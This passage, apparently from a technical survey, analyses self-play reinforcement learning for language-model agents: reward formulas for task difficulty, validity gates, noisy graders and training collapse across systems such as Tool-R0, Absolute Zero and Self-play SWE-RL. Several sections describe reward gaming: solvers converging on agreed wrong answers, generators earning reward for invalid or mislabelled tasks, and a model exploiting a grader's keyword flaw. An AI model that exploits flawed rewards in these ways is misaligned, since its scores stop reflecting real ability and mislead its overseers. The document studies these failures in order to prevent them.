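In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the generator carries out the task itself and the state it reaches becomes the solver's target, so the model doesn't write a test. This is close to the Alice and Bob scheme, except that the generator also has to describe its task in words.

The generator first explores, then uses three commands. It uses `declare` to announce a task it intends to carry out, `subtask` to mark a completed step, and `finish` to submit the final description. The system saves the state at each `subtask` and at `finish`. In a text-based household, for instance, the generator took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, marked "Cool a plate" as a subtask, returned the plate to the cabinet, and submitted the final task "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet."

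The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the final description. A program compares the changes that the solver made with the changes that the generator made. The rules allow some harmless differences, such as cooling another plate of the same kind. For subtasks that only look something up, the solver has to reproduce the relevant call and its result. The reward is

R = 1 if the final state matches, and otherwise R = (subtasks completed) / (subtasks declared).

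If the solver cools the plate but leaves it on a table, the final state is wrong, but the solver still earns 1 because it completed the only declared subtask. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt can earn as much as a successful one in this way. A printed task from a simulated music app has the same weakness. The generator declared three subtasks, ending with the creation of a playlist, and only then added the four songs that the final description mentions. A solver that completes the three subtasks but leaves the playlist empty earns the full reward. Capping partial credit below 1 would ensure that a finished task earns more than an almost finished one.

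A saved state proves that the target is reachable, but not that the description contains enough information to reach it. If the generator created a playlist called "Evening Reflections" and the description said only "Create a playlist of sad songs", the solver would be unlikely to reproduce the title or the same choice of songs. Liu and colleagues filter out descriptions that mention apps or objects the generator never used, but they do not check whether a description leaves out something the generator did. Comparing states is also stricter than using a verification function, which can ignore details such as the title.

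During training on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the share of tasks that passed the filter rose from about 45% to 80%. This isn't comparable with the 5.2% for Code-as-Task, because Liu and colleagues train their generator and don't require it to write any test code. They also compared their system with their own implementation of Self-Challenging Agents, whose generator stays untrained. The results are success rates in three environments, using 4-billion-parameter models for the first two and a 30-billion-parameter model for AppWorld:

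| Training method | ALFWorld (household) | ScienceWorld (experiments) | AppWorld (apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero without subtasks | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Explorer-Zero with subtasks | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

(The ALFWorld result without subtasks comes from a different test set, on which the version with subtasks scored 84.3%.)

Saving only the final state did not outperform the model-written tests of Self-Challenging Agents in any of the three environments. The advantage appeared only with subtasks, which give the solver credit for partial progress and also change the tasks the generator writes. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but it suggests that replacing the verification function with a saved state is not enough by itself to produce a better solver.

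The method also needs an environment whose state a program can reset, record and compare. It could work for a simulated shop or a recreated website, but not for a live booking site, where the generator would have to make a real booking to create each task.

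## Rewarding difficulty without rewarding broken tasks

Rewarding a generator only for valid tasks does not encourage it to write hard ones. In Tool-R0, "Cancel booking A17" with a matching gold call would earn the full format and validity rewards every time, but a solver that already handles such requests would learn nothing from it. Most self-play systems therefore also reward difficulty, which they measure by the solve rate s.

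This measure needs no human labels, and it relates directly to GRPO, which learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ. If a solver succeeds on a task with true probability p, the probability that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% at p = 0.5, 83% at 0.2 and 34% at 0.05, so most of the computation spent on a task the solver almost never solves is wasted.

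### Three formulas

Zhao and colleagues give the generator in Absolute Zero

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

Acikgoz and colleagues use a plateau with sloping sides. With eight attempts per task, Tool-R0's difficulty reward is

- r = 0 if no attempt matches the gold call
- r = exp(−(s − 0.25)² / (2 · 0.12²)) if 0 < s < 0.25
- r = 1 if 0.25 ≤ s ≤ 0.75
- r = exp(−(s − 0.75)² / (2 · 0.12²)) if s > 0.75.

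One match in eight gives s = 0.125, an exponent of −0.015625/0.0288 = −0.54, and a reward of 0.58. Eight matches give an exponent of −0.0625/0.0288 = −2.17 and a reward of 0.11.

In Self-play SWE-RL, where the generator plants bugs in real software, Wei and colleagues use

- r = −1 if the bug fails a validity check
- r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise, with α = 0.8.

| Successes in eight | Absolute Zero | Tool-R0 | Self-play SWE-RL |
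|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.58 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.58 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.80 |

The rewards in the first and last columns are closely related. For valid tasks, the Self-play SWE-RL reward is exactly 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward, minus 0.8, so an update that normalises rewards would treat a group of valid tasks identically under both. Both systems give invalid tasks −1, so the results differ when a group includes one. In a group with one invalid task and three valid tasks that the solver solves zero, one and four times in eight attempts, GRPO normalisation gives the never-solved task an advantage of −0.13 under Absolute Zero and −0.80 under Self-play SWE-RL. Self-play SWE-RL therefore discourages a valid but useless task almost as strongly as an invalid one.

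Tool-R0 counts only exact matches when it measures a task's difficulty, although the solver's reward gives partial credit. If the solver gets two of four values right on some attempts and three on the rest, the task earns no difficulty reward, even though the solver could learn from the differences between its attempts.

Other systems shape the reward differently. The simplest reward, in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), is 1 for any task with both successes and failures and 0 for the rest. In SPICE, Liu and colleagues use a bell curve that peaks when half the attempts succeed, which is where outcomes vary most. However, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that giving Absolute Zero a peak at one half reduced final validation accuracy by 2%.

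### How much eight attempts reveal

The generator never sees the true solve rate p, only an estimate from a few attempts. Its expected reward is therefore an average over the possible numbers of successes. For Self-play SWE-RL with eight attempts this average has a short form, because the formula 1 − 1.8s already gives −0.8 at s = 1 and needs correcting only at s = 0:

R(p) = 1 − 1.8 [p + (1 − p)⁸].

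At p = 0.05, the chance of eight failures is 0.663, so R = 1 − 1.8 × 0.713 = −0.28. The other values below are calculated the same way.

| True solve rate | Absolute Zero's formula | Tool-R0 | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −0.44 |

The raw formula of Self-play SWE-RL seems to encourage almost impossible bugs, since the reward rises as s approaches zero. The small sample prevents this, because a bug that is too hard will often have no successful attempts. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, or p ≈ 0.26, with an expected reward of 0.37. The curve is fairly flat there, and the expected reward stays above 0.3 for p from about 0.18 to 0.35.

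The value of α doesn't affect this optimum, but the number of attempts does. With 64 attempts, the optimum would fall to about 0.06. Someone who runs more attempts to get a cleaner estimate would also be asking for much harder tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

The solve-rate estimate is also noisy. For a bug with a true solve rate of 0.2, the reward in Self-play SWE-RL has a standard deviation of 0.55, more than twice the gap of 0.25 between the expected rewards at 0.2 and 0.5. Tool-R0's plateau reduces this problem for medium tasks, because anything from two to six matches earns the same reward. At a true solve rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.13 in Tool-R0 and 0.32 in Self-play SWE-RL. Acikgoz and colleagues chose the plateau to reduce this noise.

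### Broken tasks that look difficult

Hard, ambiguous and mislabelled tasks can all have the same low solve rate. Given the earlier request "Book Lucia's for four on 12 May at 19:00. Last time we were six.", a solver might get everything right in six of eight attempts and book for six people in the other two. The next table compares the rewards when the gold call is correct with the rewards when it also books for six, both for this solver and for one that makes this mistake only once.

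| Solver's attempts | Gold party size | Matches | Absolute Zero's formula | Tool-R0 | Self-play SWE-RL's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for four, 2 for six | 4 (right) | 6 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.35 |
| 6 for four, 2 for six | 6 (wrong) | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 7 for four, 1 for six | 4 (right) | 7 | 0.125 | 0.58 | −0.575 |
| 7 for four, 1 for six | 6 (wrong) | 1 | 0.875 | 0.58 | 0.775 |

When the solver is usually right, a wrong label makes an easy task look hard. A reward that rises as the solve rate falls is then higher for the wrong label than for the right one. Absolute Zero can use such a reward because Python computes its answers, and Self-play SWE-RL can because people wrote its tests. That reward would be a bad choice for Tool-R0, where the generator writes the gold call itself. Tool-R0's symmetric plateau gives the task the same reward with either label, but it doesn't reward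 the generator for correcting a wrong one.

All three systems withhold the difficulty reward, or impose a penalty, when the solver never succeeds. Acikgoz and colleagues justify this by saying that such tasks are probably ill-posed, ambiguous or unsolvable. Tasks written by people now provide good evidence for that view. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks from GitHub in which hidden tests decide the reward. They used two families of language models to look for test conditions that would reject a correct repair. They counted a suspected condition only if a model then wrote a reasonable alternative repair that the tests rejected.

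Among the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that checked a requirement missing from the task description, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the auditors added the missing requirements to the descriptions, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. Its successes did not change on tasks that the auditors measured again without editing. On one task, adding a single sentence raised successes from zero to seven. Whether an alternative repair is reasonable is a matter of judgement, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gains from correcting the descriptions show that many of these tasks were not too hard for the model.

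Giving zero reward for zero successes is therefore sensible, though it leaves some good tasks unrewarded. It also doesn't exclude flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and these would earn a difficulty reward. In the training runs that Zhang and colleagues traced, such tasks made up a fifth of the groups from which the model could learn anything.

Generated tasks can get much worse over time. R-Zero rewards its question generator most when half of the solver's attempts agree. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model judge 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero, and the share judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among the questions that R-Zero kept for their medium agreement, the share had fallen to 27.64% by the fifth round. This is probably because a question with a missing condition produces scattered answers, just as a hard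 question does.

Training on these invalid questions lowered the solver's scores. Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first averaged 46.54 on seven mathematics benchmarks and the second 49.91.

### Making validity a condition for the difficulty reward

Tool-R0 adds its rewards together, so a task that fails a check can still outscore a sound one if it has the right solve rate. Suppose the gold call for a restaurant booking omits the required `party_size`, and the solver makes the same omission in two of eight attempts. Under the printed equations, leaving out the coherence score, this task earns 3 for format, 0.6 for validity and 1 for difficulty, or 4.60 in total. That is more than a sound task earns if the solver gets it right seven times in eight (3 + 1 + 0.58 = 4.58) or every time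 (4.11).

A gate would prevent this by making validity a condition for any difficulty reward. Huang and colleagues multiply their medium-difficulty score by an indicator that is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematical optimisation problems. Its generator earns a reward only if the problem parses, it has a feasible and bounded solution, and an optimisation program solves it. The score for a valid problem depends on its structure, such as whether its constraints link several variables, rather than on how often a model solves it. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than a solve-rate reward. A wrong label cannot raise a structure-based score, but someone must know which structures are hard, which is less obvious for restaurant bookings than for optimisation problems.

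A gate removes only the defects its check detects. The party of six would pass every check in Tool-R0. Li and colleagues therefore train the solver to recognise bad questions before self-play starts. During self-play, the solver attempts each question nine times and may answer INVALID. If the share u of INVALID answers is more than half, the generator's reward is ½ − u, so six out of nine would give −0.17. Otherwise, if the question also passes a novelty check, the reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s here means the share of a fresh set of attempts that give the most common answer.

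After ten rounds, the solver scored 5.75 points higher in mathematics than its starting model, while R-Zero's solver scored 11.57 points lower. The comparison is not quite even, because a much stronger model labelled the examples that taught the first solver to spot invalid questions. A solver can also miss errors that it shares with the generator.

Another remedy is to measure solvability and difficulty with different models. *Trace2World* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate apps, measures difficulty by the learner's pass rate and solvability by the pass rate of a fixed, stronger model. If only the stronger model succeeds, the task is probably hard but possible. If both fail, the cause is unknown. This is the best of these options when a stronger model is available, but it relies on outside help, which Tool-R0 was designed to avoid.

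### What the ablations found

Researchers disagree about how much a difficulty reward helps. The most direct evidence comes from removing or changing it.

| System | Change | Effect on the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0 | No difficulty reward | 47.84 → 43.54 |
| Tool-R0 | Same plateau, but zero reward outside it | 47.84 → 44.10 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, whatever the solve rate | Almost no loss |
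| Absolute Zero, in the original experiments | Generator not trained at all | 46.8 → 45.4 |
| Absolute Zero, as rerun in *CompassPlay* | Generator not trained at all | Coding 56.91 → 55.01, mathematics 47.72 → 48.03 |

In Tool-R0, the difficulty reward accounts for 4.30 of the 6.19 points the solver gains from a trained generator. A plateau with hard edges scores only 0.56 points higher than no difficulty reward, so nearly all of the benefit seems to depend on the sloping sides. That is surprising, because with eight attempts the slopes change the reward only for tasks with one, seven or eight matches.

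Slopes could matter when, for example, a group of four tasks has 8, 8, 7 and 0 matches. With slopes, the difficulty rewards are 0.11, 0.11, 0.58 and 0, which push the generator towards the third task. With hard edges, all four are 0, and the generator gets no training signal about difficulty. An untrained generator may produce many such groups, which would be consistent with the average difficulty reward in Tool-R0 starting at only about 0.1. Still, without standard errors, the difference of 3.74 points may be partly due to chance.

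Wei and colleagues call the advantage of solver feedback "slight and largely negligible". They suggest that the generator can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number, and the standard deviation of 0.55 supports this explanation. But noise alone doesn't explain the gap between the two systems, since Tool-R0 also relies on eight attempts.

A better explanation may be that the difficulty reward serves two purposes in Tool-R0 but only one in Self-play SWE-RL. In Tool-R0, it is the only part of the generator's reward that compares the gold call with the solver's own attempts, so it discourages labels that the solver never reproduces as well as tasks of the wrong difficulty. In Self-play SWE-RL, running the original code has already shown that each bug can be repaired, so the reward is needed only to control difficulty. The prompts also do part of this, since they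 call for substantial bugs.

Shared weights could also contribute. In Self-play SWE-RL one model plays both roles, so every improvement in repairing bugs also changes the model that writes them. Tool-R0 keeps the weights separate, so without the difficulty reward its generator would learn what the solver can do only from the solver's coherence ratings. Absolute Zero, where training the generator also helps only a little, fits both explanations. Nobody has tested the explanations separately. A useful experiment would give Tool-R0 a binary reward for any task with at least one match. If that recovered most of the 4.30 points, the difficulty reward would be working mainly as a check on labels.

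The prompt can also influence difficulty. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a system for writing formally verified programs, the generator's prompt includes a target difficulty for the new task and earlier tasks labeled by their difficulty for the current solver. Removing the labels lowered results by 5.6% on average. However, the difficulties of tasks written for different targets overlapped heavily, so the prompt gave only partial control.

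### Rewarding tasks for where they move the solver

Even a perfect estimate of the solve rate would not measure what a task teaches. The solver might fail half the time both at converting dates and at copying long booking numbers, but practice at converting dates could help with many more requests. Acikgoz and colleagues note that the solve rate may be an imperfect guide to what the solver can learn, and suggest signals based on gradients.

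*CompassPlay* (September 2026) uses such a signal. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that shows how a small change in the weights would affect the model's error. The method computes one gradient, g, from a generated task and its verified solution, and another, g_ref, from a set of reference problems that represent the skills the solver should acquire. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by approximately η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

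r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

Dividing by the lengths keeps a task from scoring higher just because its gradient is large. In an invented model with two weights, let g_ref be (3, 4). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a product of 25 and a cosine of 1. A task with gradient (10, 0) has a larger product, 30, but a cosine of only 0.6, because its gradient points in a less useful direction. In single runs, the cosine beat the plain product by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics.

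The main experiment kept Absolute Zero's coding tasks and changed only the generator's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with human-written solutions, which the generator never saw. Averaged over three runs, the cosine reward gave 58.41% accuracy on coding and 50.37% on mathematics, compared with 56.91% and 47.72% for the difficulty reward. The coding gain of 1.5 points is about 3.5 times its standard error. The mathematics gain of 2.65 points is larger but less certain, because it is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

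Computing the gradients also takes time. A full run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When each was limited to 69 GPU-hours, the gradient-based reward's advantage was about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. It still uses far less compute than measuring progress directly, as an earlier system called SOAR does by training copies of the solver on groups of tasks. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, SOAR took 109 GPU-hours to run 20 steps, while the gradient-based reward took 95 to run 200.

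A second experiment, on proving theorems in the proof checker Lean, exposed a flaw in the reward. The generator wrote variations on a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof also served as the reference. The surest way to match the reference proof's gradient is to copy the theorem, and 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies by iteration 75, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the cosine by a measure of how much the wording differs kept copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 on. With this correction, the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as it did with the difficulty reward, though each reward was run only once. Rewarding only the difference in wording did worse than the difficulty reward.

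The cosine reward still needs validity checks alongside it. It applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes but not always solves, and it requires a verified solution, which Python or Lean provides. Tool-R0 has no source of verified solutions. A wrong gold call might point away from a good reference set and so receive a lower reward, but no experiment has tested this.

### Predicting difficulty without running the solver

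For software repair, a single attempt can take tens of minutes, so running eight attempts on every candidate task is hardly practical. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace these attempts with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. They run the solver on a collection of generated tasks, then train the probe to predict whether the solver will succeed on one, two or three of eight attempts, a range taken from Wei and colleagues' analysis. During the generator's training, they run each new task through a frozen copy of the original generator and use the probe's score as the reward. Invalid tasks get a fixed penalty.

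For programming tasks like those in Absolute Zero, the share of generated tasks within the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For bugs in software projects that neither the probe nor the generator had seen in training, the target was one or two successes in three attempts. The share within that range rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the share of valid bugs fell from 83.6% to 75.1%.

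The probe also worked better than the real solver attempts it was trained to predict. Training the programming generator on real attempts used about 53,700 of them and reached 14.0%, while the probe needed 22,600 attempts for its training data and reached 20.0%. Yet the probes' balanced accuracy is only 59% to 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A weak predictor can still help if its errors are not systematic, because training averages over thousands of tasks. It may even help more than real attempts, since the probe gives every valid task a graded score, whereas eight attempts give only a noisy yes or no.

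Some of the errors are evidently systematic. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of programming tasks about sorting and ordering rose from 32% before training to about 74%. Taking the lower score of two probes reduced this only to 69%, and the share of tasks in the target range fell to 17.3%. Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of combining the probe with the validity check, and the strict gate gave the best balance of useful and varied tasks.

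The probe learns from solve counts, so wrong labels in its training data will teach it to treat mislabelled tasks as suitably difficult. Python supplied the answers for the programming tasks, and for mathematics two larger models had to agree on all four of their answers. Tool-R0 would need a similar way to check answers before it could train a probe safely. The experiments also use a fixed solver, and they measure success by the share of tasks in the target range, not by how much a solver improves when it trains on them. In self-play the solver changes with every iteration, so a task that it solved in two of eight attempts may be trivial in a later iteration. The probe would then need new attempts to learn from, which would reduce the savings.

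## Deciding which tasks enter the training data

A reward changes which tasks the generator is likely to write next, but it doesn't remove the bad tasks the generator has already written. The system therefore also needs a rule for choosing which generated tasks the solver will train on.

### Scores and gates

A check can work as a score, which adds or subtracts reward, or as a gate, which rejects every task that fails it. Under an additive reward like Tool-R0's, a task can make up for a failed check with points elsewhere. Suppose the question is "Order a taxi to Lucia's for 19:00" and the gold call uses `order_taxi`, but the tool menu has only `book_table` and `cancel_booking`. The task earns all 3 format points, plus 0.2 for validity because the call's values appear in the question. If the solver also calls `order_taxi` in two of eight attempts, the task earns the full difficulty reward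 of 1. Leaving out the coherence score, it totals 4.20, more than a sound task that the solver always gets right.

| | Taxi task with a missing tool | Sound task, always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Additive reward | 4.20 | 4.11 |
| Same reward, set to 0 if the tool is missing | 0 | 4.11 |
| Gate on the training data | Rejected | Admitted |

Withholding reward for tasks that need missing tools teaches the generator to avoid them, but any it still writes can reach the solver unless they are also filtered out of the training data. Filtering alone keeps them from the solver, but the generator can still earn reward for writing them. Absolute Zero does both, since it doesn't store invalid tasks and gives the generator a reward of −1 for each.

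### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gate or the rewards matter more for keeping self-play stable. Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote Python functions with inputs and learned to predict what they print. The gate let a task into the training pool only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, every response that parsed got in.

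The generator's reward was one minus the solve rate over eight attempts. A program computed that rate by comparing the attempts with either Python's output or the output that the generator had listed for the task. In one version of the solver's reward, an answer received 1 if it matched Python's output. In the other, the reward was the fraction of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

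Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language of their own with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, `ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ADD(x, y))` means "if x is greater than y, return x − y, otherwise return x + y". For x = 2 and y = 5, it returns 7. The model could not have learned the language before, and an expression always returns the same result for the same input.

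| Generator's tasks scored against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed output | Matching executed output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executed output | Matching executed output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Matching executed output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
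| Executed output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Model before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, the choice of rewards changed scores by four points with the gate on, while removing the gate lowered them by more than 65. The models without a gate also lost the ability they had started with, and their scores on two other kinds of task, predicting inputs and writing code, collapsed.

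The results in the small language are less clear because they come from 150 test problems. The standard error is about 0.04, so the gated runs may not have improved on 0.53. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to come from the choice of test problems. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs for either language, but the gap in Python is so wide that repeats would probably not change the conclusion.

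### Two routes to collapse

Solvers collapse when they are rewarded for agreement, because they can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts answer 7 and the other six answer 9, which is correct. Each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so the rewards are 0.625 for 7 and 0.375 for 9. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.77 for the wrong answer and −1.29 for the right one. Once all 16 attempts answer 7, every advantage is zero and the reward cannot correct the mistake.

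Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the difference reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. With the gate and the same rewards, it stayed near zero. This is probably because correct attempts on a sound program agree with one another while wrong ones vary, so rewarding agreement mostly strengthens correct answers. A program that crashes has no correct answer, and the solver can earn the agreement reward by repeating any stock reply.

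Solvers graded against Python's output collapse for another reason. Without the gate, the generator writes programs whose output depends on the order of a set, the display of decimals or side effects. Python's output on one run then doesn't reliably predict its output on the next, so the solver's reward becomes uninformative. The generator's reward encourages such programs because the published formula gives the full point for a task that the solver never gets right. Absolute Zero, Tool-R0 and Self-play SWE-RL all withhold the difficulty reward in that case. The experiment therefore shows that none of the tested rewards could replace the gate, but a better difficulty reward might have slowed this second kind of collapse.

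In the small language, every valid expression has exactly one integer result, so outputs can't be ambiguous and the second route doesn't exist. Without the gate, solvers graded against that result therefore stayed near the baseline. Solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed, so ambiguous outputs can't fully explain the first route.

In Python without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the generator's reward used Python's output than when it used the generator's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, access to the truth leads the generator to write clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's attempts agree soonest on these. However, they also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Alternatively, a generator scored against the truth may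 get the most reward on tasks the solver gets wrong, where rewarding agreement does the most harm. But the generator has the same incentive with the gate on, where this pair of rewards reached 0.67, so neither explanation seems complete.

### Letting some bad tasks through

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested one that admitted every task that passed the execution check and a fraction ε of those that failed. They tried seven values of ε from 0 to 1, each time scoring the generator against its own claims and rewarding the solver for agreement.

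A leak of just 5% raised the difference between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the validation problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

A second score, averaged over several kinds of problem, did not reveal the collapse at 40%. It was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training, and it fell below that starting value only at 70%. The run with the strict gate reached 0.619 on the same score, so comparing the two runs would have exposed the problem at 40%. Someone who compares a self-play model only with its own starting point could miss that it has lost the skill it was practising.

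Loosening the gate later in training didn't help either. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy kept up with the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is surprising because the same leak from the beginning had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A late leak may be worse, but without repeat runs, the drop could also be partly due to chance.

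### How much noise fixed tasks tolerate

A collapse at 40% contrasts with experiments where the tasks stay fixed and only the grading is noisy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final reward was within one point of the reward with clean grades, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The intervals are wide, though, and the one at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

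Much of this tolerance comes from how GRPO computes advantages. Inverting the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. When p is 20%, the correct attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to an average of +1.04, so training slows but still moves in the right direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a more general rule. Let J be the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong attempt changes at the rate

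dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the model improves if J is above zero and gets worse if J is below it. Rad and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
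|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The effect changes direction at J = 0. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. The theory also predicts that noisy training with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but 1,410 steps were too few to test that.

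### Why self-play may tolerate less

Pu and colleagues apply this rule to their gate, which admits all valid tasks and a share ε of the invalid ones, so J = 1 − ε. When the gate admits 40% of invalid tasks, J is 0.6. The fixed-task theory would predict learning at this value, but they found collapse. They conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero.

The comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues measured how well a program grades attempts, whereas Pu and colleagues measured how well a gate screens tasks. The solver in the leak experiment was also rewarded for agreement rather than correctness. Nobody has repeated that experiment with a solver graded against Python's output, which would be a fairer test. Still, there are good reasons to expect self-play to be more fragile.

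Unlike a fixed set of tasks, the generator changes in response to the gate's mistakes. Suppose the gate admits 5% of invalid tasks. If half of the generator's tasks are invalid, about 5% of the admitted tasks are bad. If training pushes the invalid share up to 90%, 31% of the admitted tasks are bad. Training on these bad tasks can make the generator worse, especially when one model plays both roles, as it did here.

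Errors in self-play also tend to last, because a wrong gold answer is still wrong each time the problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new noise each time, so a problem with inverted grades on one occasion would probably have correct grades on the next. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers the model itself had written, and its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with correct answers. During training it earned 149% more reward from the wrong answers than from the correct ones, because it was already inclined to make those mistakes. With 10% wrong answers the loss was only 1.5%, so lasting errors are not always disastrous when the tasks are fixed. Zhu and Kang also found that earlier evidence that models can learn from entirely wrong answers came from a dataset in which at least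 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

A deterministic checking program makes the same mistakes every time, and consistent mistakes did the most damage in the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). The paper tested graders that wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. When a grader accepted every wrong answer containing the word "python", training collapsed. When it accepted 80% of them, training was slow but partly recovered, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error.

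Model judges also make systematic errors. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, replacing the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the best true reward from 0.900 with clean grading to 0.704, and the scores the judge gave kept rising while the true results fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true reward was 0.871. These are single runs, but the small judge did far more damage than randomly inverting 10% of the groups.

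### Tool-R0's filter

Tool-R0 cannot run its gold calls, so it must filter tasks using other evidence. After each round of generator training, Acikgoz and colleagues reduce 10,000 candidate tasks to 2,000 in three steps.

A program converts each task's question, tools and gold call into a standard signature and removes near-duplicates. Acikgoz and colleagues don't say what the signature keeps, which affects how many duplicates the program catches. If it includes argument values, requests for a table at Lucia's and at Mario's count as different tasks. Leaving those values out could help the program catch such pairs, but it could also remove requests that differ in a useful way.

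**Agreement.** The filter keeps a task only if the solver's attempts match the gold call consistently enough. The idea is that an answer the solver can reproduce is more likely to be right.

The filter sorts the remaining tasks into easy, medium and hard by solve rate, then selects a balanced mix across difficulties and domains.

The second and third steps conflict. A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the generator the full difficulty reward, but it may fail the agreement test. A strict threshold for agreement would remove most of the hard tasks, and a lenient one would keep more wrong labels. Acikgoz and colleagues don't publish a threshold, so it isn't clear how strict Tool-R0's test is.

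Acikgoz and colleagues also do not make clear whether a failed validity check ever excludes a task. They mention "structural verification" once as part of the filtering, but their step-by-step algorithm contains only the three steps above. The taxi task could therefore pass if the solver invented `order_taxi` often enough.

### When the solver vouches for the labels

Agreement between the generator and solver is weak evidence when both tend to make the same mistakes. This is a particular risk in Tool-R0's first iteration, when the solver that checks the tasks is still the untrained base model that the generator also started from.

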